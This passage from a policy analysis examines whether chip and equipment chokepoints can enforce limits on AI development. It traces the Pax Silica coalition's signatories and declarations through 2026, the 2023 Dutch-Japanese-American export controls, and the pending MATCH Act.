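Governments could in principle find smuggled chips or shut down a new fab, but they cannot take back a method once researchers know it. A government that wants to act on research therefore has good reason to do so early.

Training across many small clusters would make enforcement even harder, because each cluster could stay under the legal size. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unsupervised cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training produces. Restrictions on research would be easier to enforce while few people can advance the frontier, since a secret programme would have to recruit from a small group whose absence others might notice. These restrictions would be much less effective once AI systems could do the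 research themselves.

Deleting a dangerous model would not restore control either. Developers normally train on many machines and save copies along the way, and no government can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Governments would still have to supervise the chips that could run the model, including those in small clusters.

Barnett assumes that a given capability is equally dangerous whenever outsiders get it. This is reasonable for weapons that are much easier to use than to defend against, but too pessimistic for some other threats. For example, software that leading models have already repaired is harder for a model five years behind to attack.

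### Controlling the frontier or stopping a capability

The chokepoints could remain useful into the late 2030s to a coalition that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals, as long as more computation keeps producing better AI and the coalition protects its models from theft. Preventing any outsider from ever reaching a given dangerous capability is much harder. In the worked example, the number of chips needed falls into the hundreds within about five years, even at the slowest rate in the table. The outsider can use chips made long before, so cutting off ASML's machines or Korean memory would come too late.

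Preventing any training run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods also takes a larger coalition. Qatar could do at least nine such runs at once with the 300,000 advanced chips it may now buy, even if each chip were no faster than an H100. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it could do more than 2,000 at once on the same chips five years later. Qatar makes none of these chips, but the coalition would need its cooperation, along with that of every other government with a data centre of a few hundred chips.

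## Pax Silica and what it shows about coalition size

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the supply of AI chips, covering everything from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and logistics. Only six states are essential to a secure supply, so if chokepoints alone decided who joined, the coalition would consist of roughly those six. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, including Qatar, which makes no AI chips, but still not Taiwan, one of the six.

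### Three texts with different signatories

Governments can sign three separate documents connected with Pax Silica, and news reports often confuse them.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Policies and investment to spread AI |
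| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Which technologies and infrastructure to protect |

The counts for the first two texts come from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Signing the AI statement does not make a country a full member. Estonia signed it in June and became an observer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

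Counts of the main declaration's signatories also differ, partly because some countries attended the launch without signing. ITIF lists the first seven as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a client note by Heidlage and Kolluru for the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, counts Israel among the countries that attended but did not sign. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, called the Netherlands a formal member months before the Dutch government signed.

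In June 2026 an American official announced nine new signatories, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026), while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten. Greece probably explains the difference. Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026) counted Greece as a member in May, although Greece didn't formally sign until June. The State Department also called Norway the fifteenth signatory in May, but its list, which appears in The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), omitted Greece. The total is 24 whether Greece is counted among the first fifteen signatories or the ten new ones.

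The number of signatories reportedly reached 27 by November, though ITIF's count of 25 is better documented. The total includes the European Union as well as several of its member states.

Besides the United States, the San Francisco Declaration has five signatories in Asia and the Pacific (India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia), three in the Middle East (Israel, Qatar and the UAE) and one in Europe (the United Kingdom). *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, from the Italian news site Key4biz, relayed a newspaper report that the EU, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would sign within days. By early December there was no sign that they had. The European Commission had reservations about vague definitions and the effect on the EU's freedom to make its own rules. It also disliked the term "superintelligence", which the Trump administration has used for AI since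 September.

### Members with and without a chokepoint

Five of the six states needed for a secure supply have signed the main declaration, but only three have signed the San Francisco text.

| State | Main contribution to AI chips | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, EUV light source, chipmaking tools | December 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | Immersion machines, photoresist | December 2025 | Signed |
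| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | December 2025 | Signed |
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion machines | June 2026 | Not signed |
| Germany | EUV optics | June 2026 | Not signed |
| Taiwan | Leading-edge wafers, packaging | Endorsed the principles in January 2026 | Not signed |

Three of the first seven signatories (43 percent) were among the six essential states. Of the 18 that joined between the launch and August, only the Netherlands and Germany (11 percent) were essential, and both joined after Norway, the Philippines and Qatar. Chokepoints therefore explain only part of the early membership and hardly any of the later growth.

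This is consistent with the narrowest-step rule, which gives only a minimum size. But a coalition built for denial would have needed the Netherlands from the start, and the Netherlands did not sign Pax Silica until June 2026.

### Why Taiwan has not signed

Taiwan's absence from Pax Silica's membership has little to do with its importance to the industry. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said that Taiwan attended the launch and "contributed a great deal", according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei, and asked for room to let "sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis".

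Heidlage and Kolluru report, citing their sources, that two founding members had asked to limit Taiwan's role, but they don't name the members or give a reason. Bits&Chips presumes that China's claim to the island kept Taiwan out, which would also explain why other governments objected.

The way Taiwan endorsed the principles fits this explanation. It did so through a joint statement by the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington, which stand in for embassies, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Helberg called the statement a "major milestone" but gave no date for full membership, the Taipei Times reported. Taiwan sent a deputy minister to the June summit, and Philstar's *Pax Silica* (2026) still described it as a non-signatory participant in October.

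The United States can evidently get much of what it wants from Taiwan without Taiwan signing Pax Silica. The trade agreement reached in the same month as the joint statement commits Taiwanese companies to large investments in American chipmaking.

### Why the others joined

The Netherlands attended the launch because of ASML but did not sign, and Heidlage and Kolluru found the reason unclear. It may have been waiting for the rest of the EU. In early June, EU member states gave preliminary approval for joining, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, and the Dutch signed later that month. In its announcement, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the Government of the Netherlands stressed that the Commission and other member states would soon follow. It also gave economic reasons,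 including a stronger trading position, more financing for AI and more high-tech jobs.

India is the clearest evidence that a country can join without controlling a chokepoint. Before it joined, the Elcano Royal Institute explained that Washington had left India out because it had no frontier capability at any critical stage of production. India's technical position had hardly changed when it signed in February 2026, since its first fab was still years from opening. At the signing, Helberg spoke of "free people" joining forces and of the importance of American friendship with India, according to The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

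Other members bring money, minerals or land. Semafor's *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* reported that Helberg said he wanted Norway for its critical minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest. The Philippines also has minerals and is hosting the coalition's first infrastructure project, a 16.2 square kilometre industrial zone described in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Elcano points to the UAE's wealth funds, Israel's venture capital and Britain's role in financing European technology firms.

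Washington wants customers as well as suppliers. The political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, quoted in infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, thinks the United States is trying to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to buyers who can pay. In return, members hope for better access to technology. Heidlage and Kolluru expected members to get advanced chips and some relief from export controls, and Elcano expected allies to have priority over other buyers in a crisis.

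### What the members have agreed to do

None of the three texts limits AI development. The main declaration is not binding, and its signatories promise to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers and cooperate to protect sensitive technology. Elcano thought at the launch that it introduced no new semiconductor policy and mostly gave a common name to existing agreements.

Pax Silica's practical projects include PaxPass and Foundry School, according to Focus Taiwan's coverage of the June summit. PaxPass will combine cargo checks, AI-based risk assessment and faster customs clearance for trusted shipments, with $50 million from the United States. Foundry School, set up with Stanford University, will train engineers and entrepreneurs. These projects may help members trade with one another, but they don't give the group joint control over who gets AI chips.

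The AI Opportunity Statement commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex. Helberg said at the time that "there's no ceiling to technology" (*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026).

The San Francisco Declaration is closer to the concerns of a coalition that controls hardware. Under the full text, published by Tulsa Today, the signatories treat a technology as sensitive if hostile actors could gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage by acquiring it, or if its "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the signatories' security. They also agree to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", meaning the rules each country has or chooses to adopt. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience.

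A future working group could use the clause on misuse as a starting point for rules on dangerous AI, but nothing in the text requires this. The declaration does not limit training runs, provide for data centre inspections or set common licensing rules. Key4biz points out that it is also non-binding and provides no funds. Pax Silica is therefore an imperfect test of coalition size, because governments are likely to be choosier about partners when membership obliges them to give up sales or accept inspections.

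### The equipment controls of 2023

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had already made a costlier decision, to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The United States restricted exports of advanced equipment to China in October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell China many machines that American firms could not. In January 2023, officials from the three countries reached an unpublished understanding in Washington. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Each government used its own law, and neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules.

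Membership of this group closely matched control of the chokepoints. The Netherlands and Japan could together cut off the supply of new immersion machines, and the United States, which organised the effort, was strong in other tools. South Korea and Taiwan had some of the world's best fabs, but their participation was not necessary because they mainly bought these machines.

Small groups also agree more easily on policies that burden their members. If each government had a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, three governments would all agree 73 percent of the time, and 25 governments only 7 percent. Governments influence one another, so the difference should be smaller in practice, but each additional government with a veto still adds a chance of refusal. A non-binding declaration avoids this problem because members can decline to adopt policies they dislike.

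### Broad politics or a small core

On one reading of Pax Silica, politics and money decide who joins, so membership will stay broad whatever happens to the chokepoints. The admission of India and Norway supports this reading, as do Helberg's stated aims. He told the Financial Times that no existing group was designed to manage the AI economy, and he presented Pax Silica as an American alternative to the "digital sovereignty" promoted at the United Nations, according to XYZ. A group with those aims has good reason to recruit customers and investors, even if they make nothing that a chip factory needs.

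The other reading is that the declaration surrounds a small core of states that make the binding decisions. The 2023 controls are good evidence for this, although they came before Pax Silica and the Dutch and Japanese governments acted under American pressure. The core may sometimes be even smaller. On the day that ten governments signed the statement of principle in San Francisco, the US Commerce Department released its own binding rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*.

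The dispute over the MATCH Act supports the same conclusion. The Dutch government opposed the bill when it joined Pax Silica. It still opposed the bill in early December, as did France, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). In June, Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* expressed doubt about how much leverage the Dutch had over the bill.

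The two readings together fit the evidence better than either does alone. Politics and money explain which countries sign, but to keep equipment from China, Washington has to change or override the export rules of the countries that control the chokepoints.

Some members without a chokepoint may also be useful for enforcement. Elcano reported that smuggled chips had reached China through the UAE and Taiwan, and that Chinese-owned data centres in Malaysia and Singapore had given Chinese firms access to computing power. The UAE and Singapore have signed both the main declaration and the San Francisco text. If their governments help track chips on their territory, the coalition's breadth will help enforcement, especially of rules on data centres abroad. Malaysia has not joined, which leaves a gap in enforcement.

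### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Knowing who negotiates the next binding control and whose refusal could stop it would reveal more than new signatures on the existing texts, because both readings allow a broad declaration to grow. If India, Norway and Qatar helped the working groups draft common export rules and then adopted them, membership would mean more than the small-core reading suggests. If the United States settled the rules with the Netherlands and Japan and told the others afterwards, the core would be making the decisions.

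A change in the technology would be a cleaner test. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT began to sell high-bandwidth memory in volume, South Korea's cooperation would do less to keep such memory from China. Politics would then be the better explanation if the United States kept consulting South Korea about memory controls as closely as before, and chokepoints would be the better explanation if it turned its attention to the countries that supply CXMT's equipment.

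The MATCH Act could provide evidence sooner. If it becomes law in December 2026, the Netherlands and Japan will have until about May 2027 to align their controls with American ones, or until August with the extension in the Senate text. If both comply, the three governments that acted together in 2023 will have done so again, however reluctantly. If the Dutch refuse but ASML follows the American rules anyway, the United States will have shown that it can cut off China's access to this step without Dutch consent. If ASML keeps supplying and servicing its Chinese customers under Dutch licences, that will be evidence that a coalition needs the Netherlands.
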